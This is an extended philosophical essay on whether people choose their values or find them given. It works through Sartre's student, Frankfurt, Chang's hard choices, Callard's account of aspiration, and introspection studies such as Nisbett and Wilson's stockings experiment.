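The answer to "How should I live?" therefore depends on what the person asking already cares about, which is a factual question. Frankfurt similarly argues in *The Reasons of Love* (2004) that anyone who has standards for comparing ways of life already regards some things as mattering more than others.

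Like Frankfurt, Sartre denies that anything is important apart from people's attitudes. But Sartre ends the regress with a choice, while Frankfurt ends it with love, by which he means an involuntary concern for the good of something for its own sake. What someone loves can be a person, an ideal, a tradition or almost anything else.

Frankfurt gives good examples of such endings. If a truck is coming at the student, he will jump out of the way, and we can see that he has a reason to without knowing anything about his plans. Williams held that people have reason to go on living only because they have projects. Frankfurt thinks this describes the severely depressed, and that most of us want projects because we are going to live anyway and would rather not be bored. He says we also can't help caring about avoiding crippling injury, isolation and constant suffering. We can understand someone who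 accepts these for the sake of something else, but not someone who loves them for themselves. It is hard to believe that each of us chose to give weight to staying alive.

A realist will object to step 4. Frankfurt has shown that not every judgment of importance can rest on another, but a realist could say that some rest on nothing further, because we can simply see that they are true, as when we see that a child's agony matters. Frankfurt makes the usual complaint that realists don't explain how we see this, but that doesn't prove that only caring could end the regress.

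The cares that everyone shares also leave most questions about how to live unanswered, because wanting to stay alive and in touch with other people is compatible with very different lives. The student must rely on his more personal loves, and these conflict. To keep his discussion simple, Frankfurt stipulates that a lover is always wholehearted, though he admits that real people are endlessly ambivalent. He advises someone torn between two loves to learn more about both, since this will often make it clear that one matters more. But he allows in a footnote that a conflict within one person may be irreducible, and that the person must then either cut himself off from part of himself or live with the turmoil. If the student's conflict is irreducible, he can't use Frankfurt's theory to decide whether to go to England.

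### Whether "cannot" means "will not"

When a loan officer says that he can't approve your loan, he means that he can't do it without breaking the bank's rules, though he could sign the form. Zimmerman (1995), in *Responsibility Regarding the Unthinkable*, suspects that Luther meant something similar when he said he could do no other, and that Luther could have recanted but was quite unwilling to. He says the same of the biblical Ruth's claim that she can't abandon her mother-in-law. He admits that he can't prove this, and concludes that it is an open question whether people can do what they find unthinkable.

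Frankfurt could reply that unwillingness is what he means. Everyone agrees that Luther was unwilling, so the question is whether he could have become willing there and then. No bribe would have made him recant, though a big enough one might have swayed the loan officer. But Luther might have recanted if he had been sure that thousands of people would otherwise die. Frankfurt describes some choices as impossible under any circumstances, which fits the man with the button better than Luther, whose inability may have depended on what was at stake that day.

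The mother who had decided on adoption is a harder case for Zimmerman, because in the ordinary sense she *was* willing. But her failure doesn't prove she was unable. A man who decides to get up at six and stays in bed until eight could have got up at six. Watson's work on compulsion makes the difference between failing to do something and being unable to do it look less sharp. According to Perring, Watson doubts that even the standard examples of compulsive behavior involve desires nobody could resist. He thinks that when we call a desire irresistible, we are really saying how much self-control we can reasonably expect of people. If we treat the mother's case the same way, "she couldn't give up her child" means partly that nobody could fairly have expected her to.

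Zimmerman also discusses Peter van Inwagen's argument that no one can do a thing he regards as indefensible and has no desire at all to do. Zimmerman replies that such an act would be irrational, and so rationally inexplicable, but he doesn't see why it couldn't happen. He cites existentialist writing as evidence that we can at least conceive of it. We can, but this doesn't show that an agent could do it, since we can also conceive of many things that Luther couldn't have done.

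Suppose, however, that Zimmerman is right and Luther could have forced the words out, much as someone terrified of spiders might force himself to touch one. It doesn't follow that he could have come to value submission to Rome. He would have left the hall thinking he had betrayed God. Radical choice concerns values, and a care that fails to stop a person from acting may still stop him from holding the value the action would normally express. So Frankfurt's account may be right about what people can't simply decide to value, even if some of his cases exaggerate the limits on what they can do.

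### Whether being stuck with a care gives it authority

Frankfurt says that wholehearted love settles what a person is to care about. He considers its authority legitimate because it rests on the person's own will, as a government's authority rests on the consent of the governed. Sakovich quotes John Cottingham's complaint that this leaves us with "a depressing tautology", that people care about what they care about.

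The complaint is a little unfair, because Frankfurt thinks people are often wrong about what they care about and what it requires of them. A man can discover at forty that he never cared much about the law. But someone may know what he cares about and still wonder whether he should care about it. Susan Wolf argues that some things are more worth loving than others, and that people are better off loving those. Frankfurt replied that his account doesn't need this idea. On his view, once someone has learned all he can about himself and the things he loves, he has nothing else to get right.

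Being unable to give up a care isn't enough to give it authority over us, since we can regret the care. Suppose a woman still loves a man who treats her badly, and wishes she didn't. She can't stop by deciding to, but it would be odd to tell her that this gives her love authority over her. Frankfurt can agree, since she isn't wholehearted about loving him. But he also can't say that her wish to stop has authority, because she isn't wholehearted about that either. In his first paper, according to Perring, Watson already found problems with Frankfurt's attempt to explain identifying with a desire as wanting to have it. The woman's wish is another desire, so we need a reason to side with it. Watson would look to what she values, and she may well value her self-respect more than this man's company. His answer seems better in her case, though it raises again the question of where her values came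 from.

Zimmerman doubts that endorsing a care makes much difference even to a person's freedom. He imagines Connie, a compassionate woman who sees a bleeding child in the street and finds it unthinkable to walk past. He compares her with a man whose terror of open spaces keeps him indoors. If neither could have done otherwise, Zimmerman asks, how can Connie be free merely because she welcomes the impulse that moves her? One possible answer is that Connie would have helped even if she could have resisted her compassion, whereas the man would have gone out if he could have resisted his fear. Zimmerman isn't sure that this makes sense, because when an impulse explains what someone does, its strength is presumably part of the explanation. Still, the answer identifies a real difference between them, which explains why we would offer treatment to the man but not to Connie.

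Manipulation is a more serious problem for Frankfurt, because it can produce endorsement as well as the care itself. The Wingraves could hire a hypnotist who makes Owen devoted to the regiment, glad to be devoted to it, and unwilling to be changed back. By Frankfurt's test, his devotion would then have as much authority as Luther's faith.

Frankfurt seems willing to accept this. He says people become responsible for their characters by identifying with them, whether or not they produced those characters, and that a free will could result from chance or from causes outside a person's control. Scanlon likewise notes that a desire might be truly part of someone because of its role in his life, rather than because he freely adopted it. Frankfurt also has a good argument against the view that a care has authority only if the person chose it. He believes natural selection probably gave us our love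 of living, and nobody thinks less of that love because we didn't choose it.

But even a critic who doesn't require Owen to choose his cares can object that the hypnotist removed his hatred of military life without giving him any chance to act on it. A father who teaches a small child to love music doesn't override anything comparable. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity*, a reply to Frankfurt, goes further, arguing that cares are autonomous only if the agent could have freely formed different ones. This condition would rule out the cares the hypnotist produced, but it might also rule out many that people form in an ordinary childhood.

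The critic's narrower objection seems right, and Owen's present approval of his devotion doesn't answer it, because the hypnotist produced the approval too. So wholeheartedness isn't enough to give a care authority. But Owen's will is still limited, since he is now as unable to desert the regiment as he once was to join it. The objection also doesn't support Sartre, because Owen didn't choose either attitude.

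### Weakening a care over time

Someone who can't speak Swahili today can start lessons and speak it next year. Zimmerman makes the same point about Connie. She may be unable to walk past the child now, but she can start hardening herself, and in time she may be able to ignore such cries.

Frankfurt accepts that love comes and goes, and that people can take steps that make it more or less likely to last. But he says a wholehearted lover can't bring himself to take steps against his own love, because he has no desire for it to end. Connie could harden herself only if she had a motive, such as exhaustion from too many bleeding children.

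This is true partly by definition. Frankfurt counts people as wholehearted only if they have no motive for weakening their love, so we can't learn from his claim how many people are wholehearted. Most of us probably have mixed feelings about most of what we love. A mother whose grown son keeps stealing from her may love him dearly and be unable to stop caring immediately. She can still decide to see less of him and not answer his calls, partly in the hope of minding less.

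People also weaken their cares without meaning to. A man who loves his village takes a job in the city to support his parents there, and ten years later finds that he has no wish to go back. He never tried to weaken his love of the village. He might have refused the job if he had foreseen this change, but people seldom foresee such changes well.

So what someone cares about can limit what he can will now much more than it limits what he will value later. If the student can't bring himself to leave his mother this winter, telling him that he is free won't enable him to go. But he could take work in another town and write home less often, and by the following winter he might be able to leave for England. He would do this *in order to* become able to leave only if he already had some wish to go, which he does. Without that wish, he might still take the job for the money, and his feelings might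 change anyway.

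## Committing oneself and learning to value: two intermediate positions

Sartre's student may be equally able to bring himself to leave or to stay, yet find nothing in his inclinations that ranks the two. Chang thinks he can still give himself a reason by committing to one. Callard is less interested in the moment of decision. She thinks people acquire many of their values by working towards them for months or years, guided by something they only partly understand.

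### Neither better, nor worse, nor equal

Suppose a graduate can choose between a legal career that pays $150,000 a year and a philosophical career that pays much less but lets her think about what she likes. She has compared them for months, and neither seems better. The small-improvement argument shows that it doesn't follow that they are equally good.

1. The legal career at $150,000 is neither better nor worse than the philosophical career.
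2. The legal career at $151,000 is better than the same career at $150,000.
3. If two things are equally good, anything better than one of them is better than the other.
4. So if the two careers were equally good, the legal career at $151,000 would be better than the philosophical career.
5. But it isn't better, because an extra $1,000 doesn't settle the matter.
6. So the two careers were not equally good.

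If a shopper were choosing between identical tins of soup and one had a ten-cent coupon stuck to it, she would pick that one. But the graduate can take the extra money seriously and still be as torn as before.

In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang argues that such careers are on a par. They can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equal. She thinks this makes choosing between them hard, and she rejects three more familiar explanations: that we don't know enough, that the values involved have no common measure, and that the options can't be compared at all. The last two are easy to confuse, but things without a common measure can still be compared. For example, money and friendship have no common unit, but a lifelong friend is clearly worth more than a dollar.

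Anyone who says that the graduate doesn't know enough will reject the first step of the argument. Suppose the philosophical career is exactly as good as a legal career paying $170,000. Then philosophy is better than law at $150,000, and still better at $151,000. If the graduate knows only that the break-even salary is between $120,000 and $200,000, she will be unsure at $150,000, and the extra $1,000 won't resolve her doubt. So we would expect her to hesitate if one career were better and she couldn't tell which.

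According to Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, part of Chang's answer is that a person can be practically certain that her options are on a par, in the sense that more thinking is unlikely to improve her view enough to be worth the trouble. This is a good reason for the graduate to stop looking for the break-even salary, but it doesn't prove that there isn't one. A better reason to doubt that it exists is that it's hard to see what would make $170,000 right and $171,000 wrong. If the answer depends on what the graduate cares about, her cares are surely not that precise. A realist who thinks that facts about value don't depend on the graduate's cares could still insist on an exact figure.

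Other philosophers, including John Broome, think the comparison is vague. No exact number of hairs separates a bald man from one who isn't bald, and adding a hair to a borderline case usually leaves it borderline. Similarly, there may be no exact salary at which law becomes better than philosophy, and $150,000 and $151,000 may both fall in the borderline range. On this view, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that law is better. Chang thinks it is definitely false that law is better and definitely false that philosophy is better. The small-improvement argument can't show which view is right, because on both views the extra $1,000 will make no difference.

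As Tenenbaum notes, sometimes even a large improvement doesn't settle such a choice. If the graduate would be just as torn at $180,000, it is a little odd to call the two careers roughly equal at $150,000.

That leaves the view that the careers can't be compared. A common argument against it imagines a badly paid legal job, mostly spent evicting people, that is clearly worse than the philosophical career. We then improve the job a little at a time until it becomes the good one. If no small improvement could turn a job that is comparable with philosophy into one that isn't, the good job must be comparable too. This argument is suggestive, but small steps can add up to a large change, just as plucking a man's hairs one at a time eventually makes him bald even though no single hair seems to make the difference.

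The student's case doesn't depend much on which view is right. If his options are on a par or incomparable, or if it is vague which is better, he has no prior standard that ranks them. If one is better and he can't tell which, there is a right answer, but he can't use it to decide this winter.

### Creating a reason by committing

Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, begins with Harry, who is $50 short of the price of a Broadway ticket. If Harry is your regular barista, you may have reason to tip him generously, but probably not to pay for his ticket or give him a kidney. If you have committed yourself to him as your partner, you may have reason to do both. Chang thinks that when you commit yourself, you *will* that his interests be a reason for you, and that under the right conditions this act of will makes them one.

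This is different from making Harry a promise. The other person has to know about a promise, and normally comes to rely on it. But the student could commit himself to his mother while she was asleep, and never tell her. Chang thinks romantic comedies portray this correctly. Just before a woman boards her plane, the carefree bachelor resolves by himself that she is the one for him, and the vows come later. Vows made without that resolution would still have obliged him, but they would have seemed hollow.

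Committing also differs from picking. Suppose the student tosses a coin in January, stays at home because of the result, and in March hears of a boat that could take him to England. He has as much reason to board it as he had to leave in January, and the coin toss gives him no reason to refuse. If he had committed himself to his mother, her need for company would count for more than it did before, and he would have a reason not to board.

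Voluntarists think that reasons come from the will, and Chang calls her view hybrid voluntarism because she thinks only some of them do. She contrasts it with the usual Kantian approach, which tries to derive all practical reasons from what a rational will *must* will. Chang's created reasons come from what a person is free to will or not. As Tenenbaum explains her position, the facts about value first rule out many options, such as contract killing as a career for anyone and neurosurgery for someone with clumsy hands. If tax accounting and landscaping are both still open and on a par, a person may then make herself into an accountant or a landscaper by creating reasons to be one.

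Under this restriction, Owen Wingrave cannot give himself a reason to enlist just by deciding to, because his existing reasons weigh strongly against it. The student has strong reasons both to go and to stay, so he can create a further reason by deciding.

Even so, it is strange that a person could create a reason by willing it. Chang admits in *Voluntarist reasons* that the general approach strikes many philosophers as "too bizarre to be taken seriously." Promising makes it look less strange, since we can give ourselves a new duty by saying a few words. But promises normally involve another person who can hold us to them, and Chang's commitments don't.

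So it is unclear how firmly a commitment could hold the student in March. Chang mentions the philosopher Connie Rosati's distinction between two ways of abandoning a promise to oneself. Someone who has promised herself to quit smoking can break the promise, or she can change her mind about whether to hold herself to it. The student could likewise board the boat in spite of his commitment, or he could end the commitment and then board. If nothing counts against ending it, the reason he created will bind him only until he chooses to end the commitment. A defender of Chang could answer that this is often long enough, because a commitment that lasts two years can guide many smaller decisions, and by then the student may have other reasons to stay.

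Chang also says that people can commit without noticing. After a few years of living with Harry, a woman may find that most of her plans include him and that she would give him a kidney, though she can't remember deciding anything. Chang thinks she may have resolved unconsciously that he was the one, or may have become committed without any decision at all. Frankfurt would say that she had come to love him, and it isn't obvious what an unnoticed act of will would add. Sartre similarly held that a conscious choice to marry expresses an earlier, more spontaneous one. Chang's account is more convincing when the person can say what she resolved, but if it is limited to those cases, it covers fewer of the attachments that give us reasons.

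### Whether the commitment has a reason behind it

Tubert's view that existential choices are nonrational suggests an objection to Chang. If the student has a reason to commit himself to his mother rather than to the Free French, that reason already favored staying, so the options weren't on a par. If he has no such reason, the commitment is itself nonrational. He can't appeal to the reason that the commitment will create, because he doesn't have it until he commits.

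Chang would accept that no reason settles which commitment the student makes. She says our commitments can be up to us because reasons need not compel them, and that a person in an on-again, off-again relationship may be rational whether or not they commit. So Chang and Tubert seem to agree about what happens when the student commits, but disagree about whether to call it rational. Chang calls a choice rational if it breaks no requirement of reason, and she regards using one's will to commit in such cases as part of being a rational agent. Tubert calls the student's commitment nonrational because reason doesn't determine it.

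Chang's position on criteria is therefore closer to Sartre's than it first appears, because the student's commitment is a choice that no prior standard settles. But Sartre thought the student's love for his mother counted for nothing until he gave it weight, whereas Chang thinks it had already helped to put the two options on a par. The student's commitment adds to reasons he already had, and he couldn't have used it to justify informing on the neighbors.

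Another view of what happens when reasons run out gives inclination a larger part. In *When Reasons Run Out*, Kay discusses Ann, who is choosing between vanilla and chocolate ice cream. Neither flavor is objectively better, but she likes vanilla and detests chocolate, so vanilla is clearly the sensible choice. A follower of Hume will say that liking vanilla gives her a reason to choose it. Others say that she has a reason only because she will enjoy it more. Kay replies that what we favor seems to matter even when pleasure isn't at issue, for example when someone has two equally painful headaches and can relieve only one.

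Kay proposes that when Ann can't decide by judging what she has most reason to do, rationality permits her to choose vanilla just because she favors it, although her favoring it isn't a reason. Kay considers treating Ann's preference as a useful device for deciding, like tossing a coin, but finds this inadequate because her liking for vanilla supports choosing it in a way that a coin landing heads does not.

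If Kay is right, the student could let his longing for adventure tip him towards England without pretending that it made going any better, and he wouldn't need to create a reason to go. But this works best for someone who clearly favors one option, as Ann favors vanilla. The student longs for adventure and also dreads leaving his mother alone, and he may have gone to see Sartre because he didn't clearly favor either course.

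### Why such choices are hard

Tenenbaum separates several kinds of difficulty that philosophers often treat as one. Driving over a trusting raccoon to save a child is painful, but the decision takes little thought. Stepping into a cold shower takes willpower. Deciding whether to file taxes jointly with a spouse takes a lot of thought but may not be upsetting. Choosing between careers or ways of life is often painful and also takes a lot of thought. This is puzzling if the options are on a par, because a person who knows that neither is better already knows that she may choose either.

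He imagines an academic called Mary who has advised many colleagues on whether to retire early. Each time, she listened to the details and concluded that retiring and staying on were on a par. When her own turn comes, she has no reason to think that she is different, so she can be practically certain that either choice is permissible. But it would be bizarre for her to choose one on that basis without thinking about her own life.

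Tenenbaum argues that none of the usual theories can explain why. If Mary knows that her options are roughly equal, or that the comparison is vague, more thinking seems pointless. Chang can say that Mary still has to decide who to be. But when Mary thinks about retirement, she keeps weighing grandchildren against salary, just as she would if she expected one option to be better. According to Chang, those reasons have already run out, so it is unclear what Mary could be deliberating *about* when she decides which reasons to create.

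His explanation is that a rational person must choose the right option for the right reason. Suppose a menu offers asparagus soup, which is tasty and healthy, a cheese soufflé, which is tastier but unhealthy, and raw broccoli, which is healthier but not tasty. Someone who orders the soup because it is both tasty and healthy has chosen well, but someone who orders it only because it is tasty has made a mistake, since the soufflé is tastier. So whether it is all right to order the soup depends on why one orders it.

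The same goes for Mary. Suppose she retires to move to Minnesota and be near her family, and thinks she will have just enough money. She has deleted the emails explaining that she could work from Minnesota and keep her salary. Retiring early would have made sense if she wanted to become a novelist, but it is a poor way to move closer to her family. Her colleagues' cases showed her only that there was some good reason to retire, and she still had to check whether her own reason was a good one.

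Sartre's student could make a similar mistake. If he leaves for England simply because he wants to fight the Germans, he may have overlooked a resistance group near his home that would let him fight and go on living with his mother. Leaving might still make sense if he wanted to fly a bomber. Even if Sartre had assured him that his two options were on a par, he would have been foolish to stop thinking then.

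Tenenbaum explains very well why the student should keep thinking, without appealing to created reasons. But after checking everything he can, the student may still have a good reason to go and a good reason to stay, neither of which defeats the other. Tenenbaum accepts this. On his theory, instrumental rationality requires people to pursue compatible ends and take the means to them, but it doesn't usually determine which of two conflicting ends to give up. He does find some truth in voluntarism, because people work out the details of their ends as they pursue them. If Mary retires to write a novel and decides to write in the mornings, she acquires a reason not to babysit before lunch.

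### Whether anyone can give herself a new value

A person who carries out a choice may also come to value things she didn't value when she made it. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, asks how this change could be the person's own doing. Callard adapts a dilemma from Galen Strawson, who argued that people aren't morally responsible for acting on their values because they can't create those values.

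1. A person's new value either follows from values she already has or it doesn't.
2. If it follows, she has only worked out what she was already committed to, so she hasn't created anything new in herself.
3. If it doesn't follow, she acquired it by accident, on a whim or through someone else's influence, so she has changed but hasn't changed *herself*.
4. So nobody can give herself a new value.

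Suppose a man who values his health realizes that he ought to run, and comes to value running. He has found a means to something he already valued. The change looks more impressive if he used to hate running, but then we need to know why he gave up that hatred instead of his concern for his health. If he cared about his health more than he hated running, he was still working out the consequences of his existing values. Otherwise, we have no explanation for what he did.

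Callard applies the dilemma to Sartre's student. If he cared deeply about both his mother and his country, then in choosing his mother he developed a care he already had and did not create a new one. The dilemma also applies to how he came to care about her. If we keep going back, we reach a child who couldn't yet create anything. A defender of radical choice could say that the student's *ranking* was new, even if his cares weren't. But unless something in the student favored that ranking, the third step applies to it.

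The dilemma is therefore a problem for both sides. Followers of Hume usually describe people as working out what follows from their existing motives, and Taylor complained that Sartre's radical chooser simply throws himself one way. It is also a problem for views on which a person's earlier self determines what her later self has reason to do. Raz compares acquiring a goal to making a promise. A father who foolishly promises his son fireworks may then have a duty to provide them. Callard asks why he made the promise. Either an earlier commitment led him to make it, or he made it arbitrarily. The same question arises for Chang's commitments.

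Callard also argues that we can't give ourselves new values just by evaluating the ones we have. We can endorse only what we already value, and judging that we ought to value something is not yet valuing it. A woman may conclude from her feminism that she ought to care about political activism and still be completely indifferent to it. In *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting with the economist Robin Hanson, Callard describes valuing as a set of dispositions to believe that something is valuable, to want to engage with it and to feel certain things about it. A judgment can produce the belief without the desire or the feelings.

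### Learning to love music

Callard answers that the dilemma leaves out people who are learning to value something. For example, a student might take a class because she doesn't yet love classical music but wants to. She arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she won't go to the movies instead, and pinches herself to stay awake during the slow movement. She cares a good deal about what her teacher thinks of her. She might get through an opera by promising herself a chocolate bar at the end.

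A music lover doesn't behave this way, and the chocolate isn't why she is taking the class. But she doesn't know exactly why she is taking it, because the best reason for learning to love music is whatever music lovers hear in it, and she can't hear that yet. Callard calls her reason *proleptic* because it anticipates a reason she will grasp fully only later. For now, she has an inkling that there is something in the music and a sense that she is missing most of it.

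Callard calls this process aspiration. The aspirant's new value doesn't follow from her old ones, and she may have to neglect some of those to pursue it. But she doesn't acquire it on a whim, because she spends years working for it. Strawson's dilemma seemed to cover every case because it rested on the assumption that if the two selves are connected, the later one must answer to the earlier one's values. In Callard's account, the earlier self answers to the later one's values. The student judges her present efforts by the standards of the music lover she is trying to become. She sees herself as an imperfect version of that person and hopes that person will approve of her.

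Callard says the student's present desires and beliefs cause her to go to class, so the future isn't causing the past. We refer to the later self only when we ask whether those desires and efforts are any good. Similarly, a child's first attempts at writing the letter *a* have ordinary causes, but we judge them by a letter the child can't yet write.

Callard argues that the value of music can't explain the student's behavior unless we also mention her future self. Pinching oneself is a response to music only if we see it as a step towards listening without having to, so the explanation must include her later, fuller appreciation. This accounts well for what makes her behavior intelligible, but less well for what gives her later standards their authority. An ambitious young man in a criminal gang may admire the older members, imitate their cruelty although it makes him sick, and work hard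 for years until he enjoys it. His later self will approve of everything he did. If that approval were enough, he would have learned to value something in just the way that the music student did.

Callard describes aspiration as learning, and people can learn only if there is something to get right. So she needs a way to say that music is worth loving and cruelty isn't. A realist can say this easily. A follower of Hume can say that most of us, given our other values, have excellent reasons to oppose the gang. But neither can rely on the gangster's later self to condemn him, just as we couldn't rely on the hypnotized Owen to object to the regiment.

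### Whether the wish to learn is an inclination

The music student starts with a wish to appreciate music more. Callard herself says that people who partly appreciate certain values may also have "the inclination to appreciate them more." She is writing about such values in general, but the description fits the student. The student didn't choose this wish and had it before she enrolled, so an inclination seems to guide her choice after all.

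Callard says something similar in her conversation with Hanson. She thinks we can criticize one value only from the standpoint of another, as when someone asks whether her love of buying dresses leaves enough space in her bedroom. But she thinks we can also improve our values more radically, by trying "to come more fully to value something that you already value." If the aspirant already values music a little, Williams could say that her motivational set contains the beginnings of her love of it.

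Williams could also compare the music student to someone who wants an entertaining evening and has to work out what would entertain him. Callard rejects this comparison. The man doesn't yet know what he will do that evening, but he knows why he is finishing his work in the afternoon, because he won't enjoy anything with work left to do. The student can't fully say why she is buying a bus pass to get to her class, because she can't fully say why she is taking the class. She also can't tell how well she is doing, so she relies on her teacher.

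Despite this difference, she still has a guiding inclination, but it doesn't contain the standard she will eventually use. At the start she wants to hear what her teacher hears. Ten years later she can tell a routine performance of a Schubert sonata from a great one, and she couldn't have learned how by reflecting on her original wish. Williams could accept this, since he allows imagination and even conversion to change what a person wants. He would find it harder to say that she already had a reason to value everything she comes to care about, because she couldn't have reached it by deliberating beforehand.

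So inclination seems to limit where she can start more than where she can end up. Callard illustrates this with the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who have to rebuild their boat at sea. Philosophers often use the image to show that we can revise our values only from within. Callard agrees, but points out that the sailors needn't keep the same design. They could turn a rowboat into a trireme, one plank at a time.

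Not everyone who takes up a new life is an aspirant. Callard discusses an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager. His parents disapproved, so he went to MIT and worked in computing and then on Wall Street, until he quit and went to clown school. He needed courage, but he had very little to learn about what he valued. Hume's followers can easily explain his choice, because he acted on a desire he already had.

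It is harder to explain where the first inkling comes from. Callard allows that it may come from outside. A man who happens to live in Osaka may eat so well that he becomes curious about food. Strawson could say that the man was simply lucky to be in Osaka, and lucky to have the patience to develop his curiosity. That seems true. Callard can reply that many people eat well in Osaka without learning to cook, and that the man's years of effort didn't merely happen to him. But the effort explains how he came to value food so highly, not why he was interested in it at all. This doesn't help a defender of radical choice, since the man didn't choose his first interest either.

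### Where commitment and learning give out

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when a person can't know what it is like until she has had it, and it changes what she cares about. Paul's best-known example is having a first child. A woman who has never been a mother may be unable to imagine how she would feel about her own child, and she may be able to predict little from her present preferences about those she would have as a mother.

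This is a problem for Chang, because a person can create a reason only after her given reasons have run out. To know that they have, the woman would have to compare a life with a child to a life without one. But she may be unable to tell whether the two are on a par or whether one would be far better for her. She can still commit herself to having a child, but she may do so in ignorance of a reason that would have settled the question. Paul suggests that she could instead ask whether she wants to *discover* what that life is like. This gives her a basis for choosing, but only because she already is or isn't curious about it.

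Callard can handle this case better, since she never supposed that the woman could assess motherhood in advance. She thinks people often start families with only a dim idea of the value of raising children, and learn that value by raising them. The woman might spend a summer looking after her nephews and find that she wants more of that life. But aspiration takes time, and a person can usually turn back, as the music student can by dropping the class in the third week. The woman can't turn back in this way once she has a child.

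The big decisions that Ullmann-Margalit called opting are irrevocable, and some people have to make them before they have learned much about either life. The student is in this position if a guide is leaving for the Pyrenees on Tuesday. He has no time to become a soldier gradually, and he may have no idea what soldiers value in that life. He could still commit himself before the guide leaves, if Chang is right that he can do so without a reason that favors one side. He might spend the next two years learning what he had committed himself to, and discover that he cares about it for reasons he couldn't have given when he left.

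## What introspection and experiments show about the source of values

If someone asked the student years later how he made up his mind, he might say that the decision just came to him, or that he tried to stay at home and couldn't. Philosophers on both sides rely on reports like these, usually about their own experience. Such reports are good evidence only if people can observe fairly well what goes on when they choose, and psychologists have doubted this since at least the 1970s.

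### Two arguments from introspection

Cohen describes how a hard decision feels. The student thinks he should go, then that he shouldn't, then that he should after all. When he decides, the decision seems to come from nowhere. A defender of radical choice might use this experience to support their view.

1. When the student decided, he noticed nothing that settled the matter.
2. If something had settled it, he would have noticed it.
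3. So nothing settled it.

The second premise assumes that introspection misses nothing important, but Cohen grants that the student may have had a weighty subconscious reason, or may have given one of his conscious reasons extra weight without realizing it. Cohen says only that nobody has proved that this must happen. The philosopher David Velleman, whom Cohen quotes, thinks that people feel radically free because of "a failure to engage in genuine self-inquiry."

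If hunger tipped the student towards leaving without his noticing, his choice had a cause but still no criterion. If he was instead using a standard without noticing it, as Hare's trappers do, that is a more serious problem for the argument.

The other side has its own argument from introspection.

1. A person tries to value cruelty for its own sake, and fails.
2. If his values were up to him, he would have succeeded.
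3. So his values are not up to him.

The first premise here relies on introspection. The person must be able to tell that he really tried, and that he failed because he couldn't do it, not because he didn't want to. This is hard to tell, as it was with Luther. Someone who tries this in an armchair probably wants to test a theory, and he would be horrified if he succeeded. He also gives up after a minute or so, whereas the young man in the criminal gang took years to learn to enjoy cruelty.

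The second premise is too strong as well. A person might be unable to value cruelty and still be free to decide whether his mother or his country comes first. At best, the argument shows that *some* values are not up to us, which is less than Sartre's opponents need to show.

### Finding out and making up one's mind

Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) complicates both arguments. Moran distinguishes two ways of coming to know one's own attitude. A person can learn about it from evidence, much as someone else would. For example, a woman might learn from her therapist, and from her own sharp remarks at family dinners, that she resents her brother. A person can also come to know her attitude by making up her mind. If someone asks this woman whether she believes it will rain, she looks at the sky, not into herself. By concluding that it will rain, she comes to know what she believes.

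Moran thinks the second way is normal for attitudes we hold for reasons. He discusses a gambler from *Being and Nothingness* who sincerely resolved to quit and is now near the tables. If the gambler regards his resolution as a fact about his psychology, he will wonder how strong it is and whether it will hold. But his resolution wasn't a prediction. It can keep him from playing only if he still thinks he shouldn't play, so he has to make up his mind again.

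The student was probably thinking about his mother and the war, not about his own mind. If his love for his mother guided him, he may have experienced it as the fact that she would be alone. So if he looks inside himself for what settled the matter and finds nothing, he may need to look instead at how he saw her situation. But Sartre can use Moran's distinction too. If the student ranked the two claims only by making up his mind, there was no earlier ranking for him to find.

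Moran's distinction suggests another explanation of why a person can't value cruelty. When he thinks about someone kicking a dog and sees nothing good in it, he may have reached a verdict about cruelty rather than run into an obstacle in himself. Similarly, a man who can't believe that Paris is in Spain, even if you offer him money, has made up his mind on the evidence and isn't struggling against an inclination. A realist will like this comparison, but a follower of Hume will say that there is no such evidence about cruelty and that the person's verdict expresses his dislike of it. Either way, the report "I tried and couldn't" isn't enough to show that an inclination was responsible.

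### Learning one's values from how things feel

John Wentworth and David Lorell give discovery a much larger role than Moran does. They think people form beliefs about their own values as they do about other facts, and that felt rewards such as pleasure and disgust are part of the evidence. In one of their examples, a person tries escamoles, enjoys them, and concludes that they are good. Then he learns that they are ant larvae and feels disgusted. On reflection, he decides the disgust comes from a built-in aversion to eating insects, so he gives it less weight as evidence about what he values.

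His reasoning is ordinary reasoning about causes. A wet sidewalk suggests rain, but less strongly once you learn that the sprinkler was on, because the sprinkler already explains the water. Similarly, the student might dread crossing the Pyrenees and wonder whether fighting matters little to him. If he remembers that he has always been afraid of heights, he can mostly discount the dread as evidence of that.

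Wentworth and Lorell point out that people often talk as if they had been mistaken about their values, as when someone says he thought he wanted to be a lawyer until he tried it. One reply is that he learned something about the law, not about his values. And if a boy worshipped fame at sixteen and finds this embarrassing at thirty, the simplest explanation is that his values changed, not that he discovered what they had always been.

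Each description seems right about some cases. The man who discovers at forty that he never cared much about the law may have ignored years of boredom, and he has learned something about himself. The boy who worshipped fame probably did value it. Wentworth and Lorell can accept this, because they allow that values change. They claim only that people *reason* as if they had values to discover, and leave open how far such values exist.

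A harder objection concerns which feelings count as evidence. Suppose a woman who loves singing falls ill, and singing feels pointless until she recovers. She could say that the illness interfered with her enjoyment of something she valued all along, or that she values singing only when she is well. Her feelings fit both descriptions. Wentworth and Lorell reply that some uncertainty is normal even with all the evidence. But if her feelings leave the question open, she may have to decide which ones to trust, and Sartre would call that a choice. An opponent of Sartre would say that she trusts her healthy self because she already cares about the life she leads when well.

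### Four identical pairs of stockings

Much of the psychological debate goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In their most famous study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passersby which was the best. From left to right, the pairs got 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent of the votes. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

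Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices using general ideas about why anyone would choose such a thing, such as the finer knit of a pair of stockings, rather than by observing what went on in their minds. The review *Self-Knowledge* describes how some errors about oneself have a motive, but the people choosing stockings had no obvious reason to deceive themselves about their choice.

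The passersby were picking, like the shopper with identical tins of soup, but unlike the shopper, they thought they were choosing. This somewhat helps a defender of radical choice, because it shows that people can sincerely give reasons for a selection that no reason settled. But it weakens the argument that relies on a decision seeming to come from nowhere. If position influenced the passersby without their noticing, something could have influenced the student without his noticing either.

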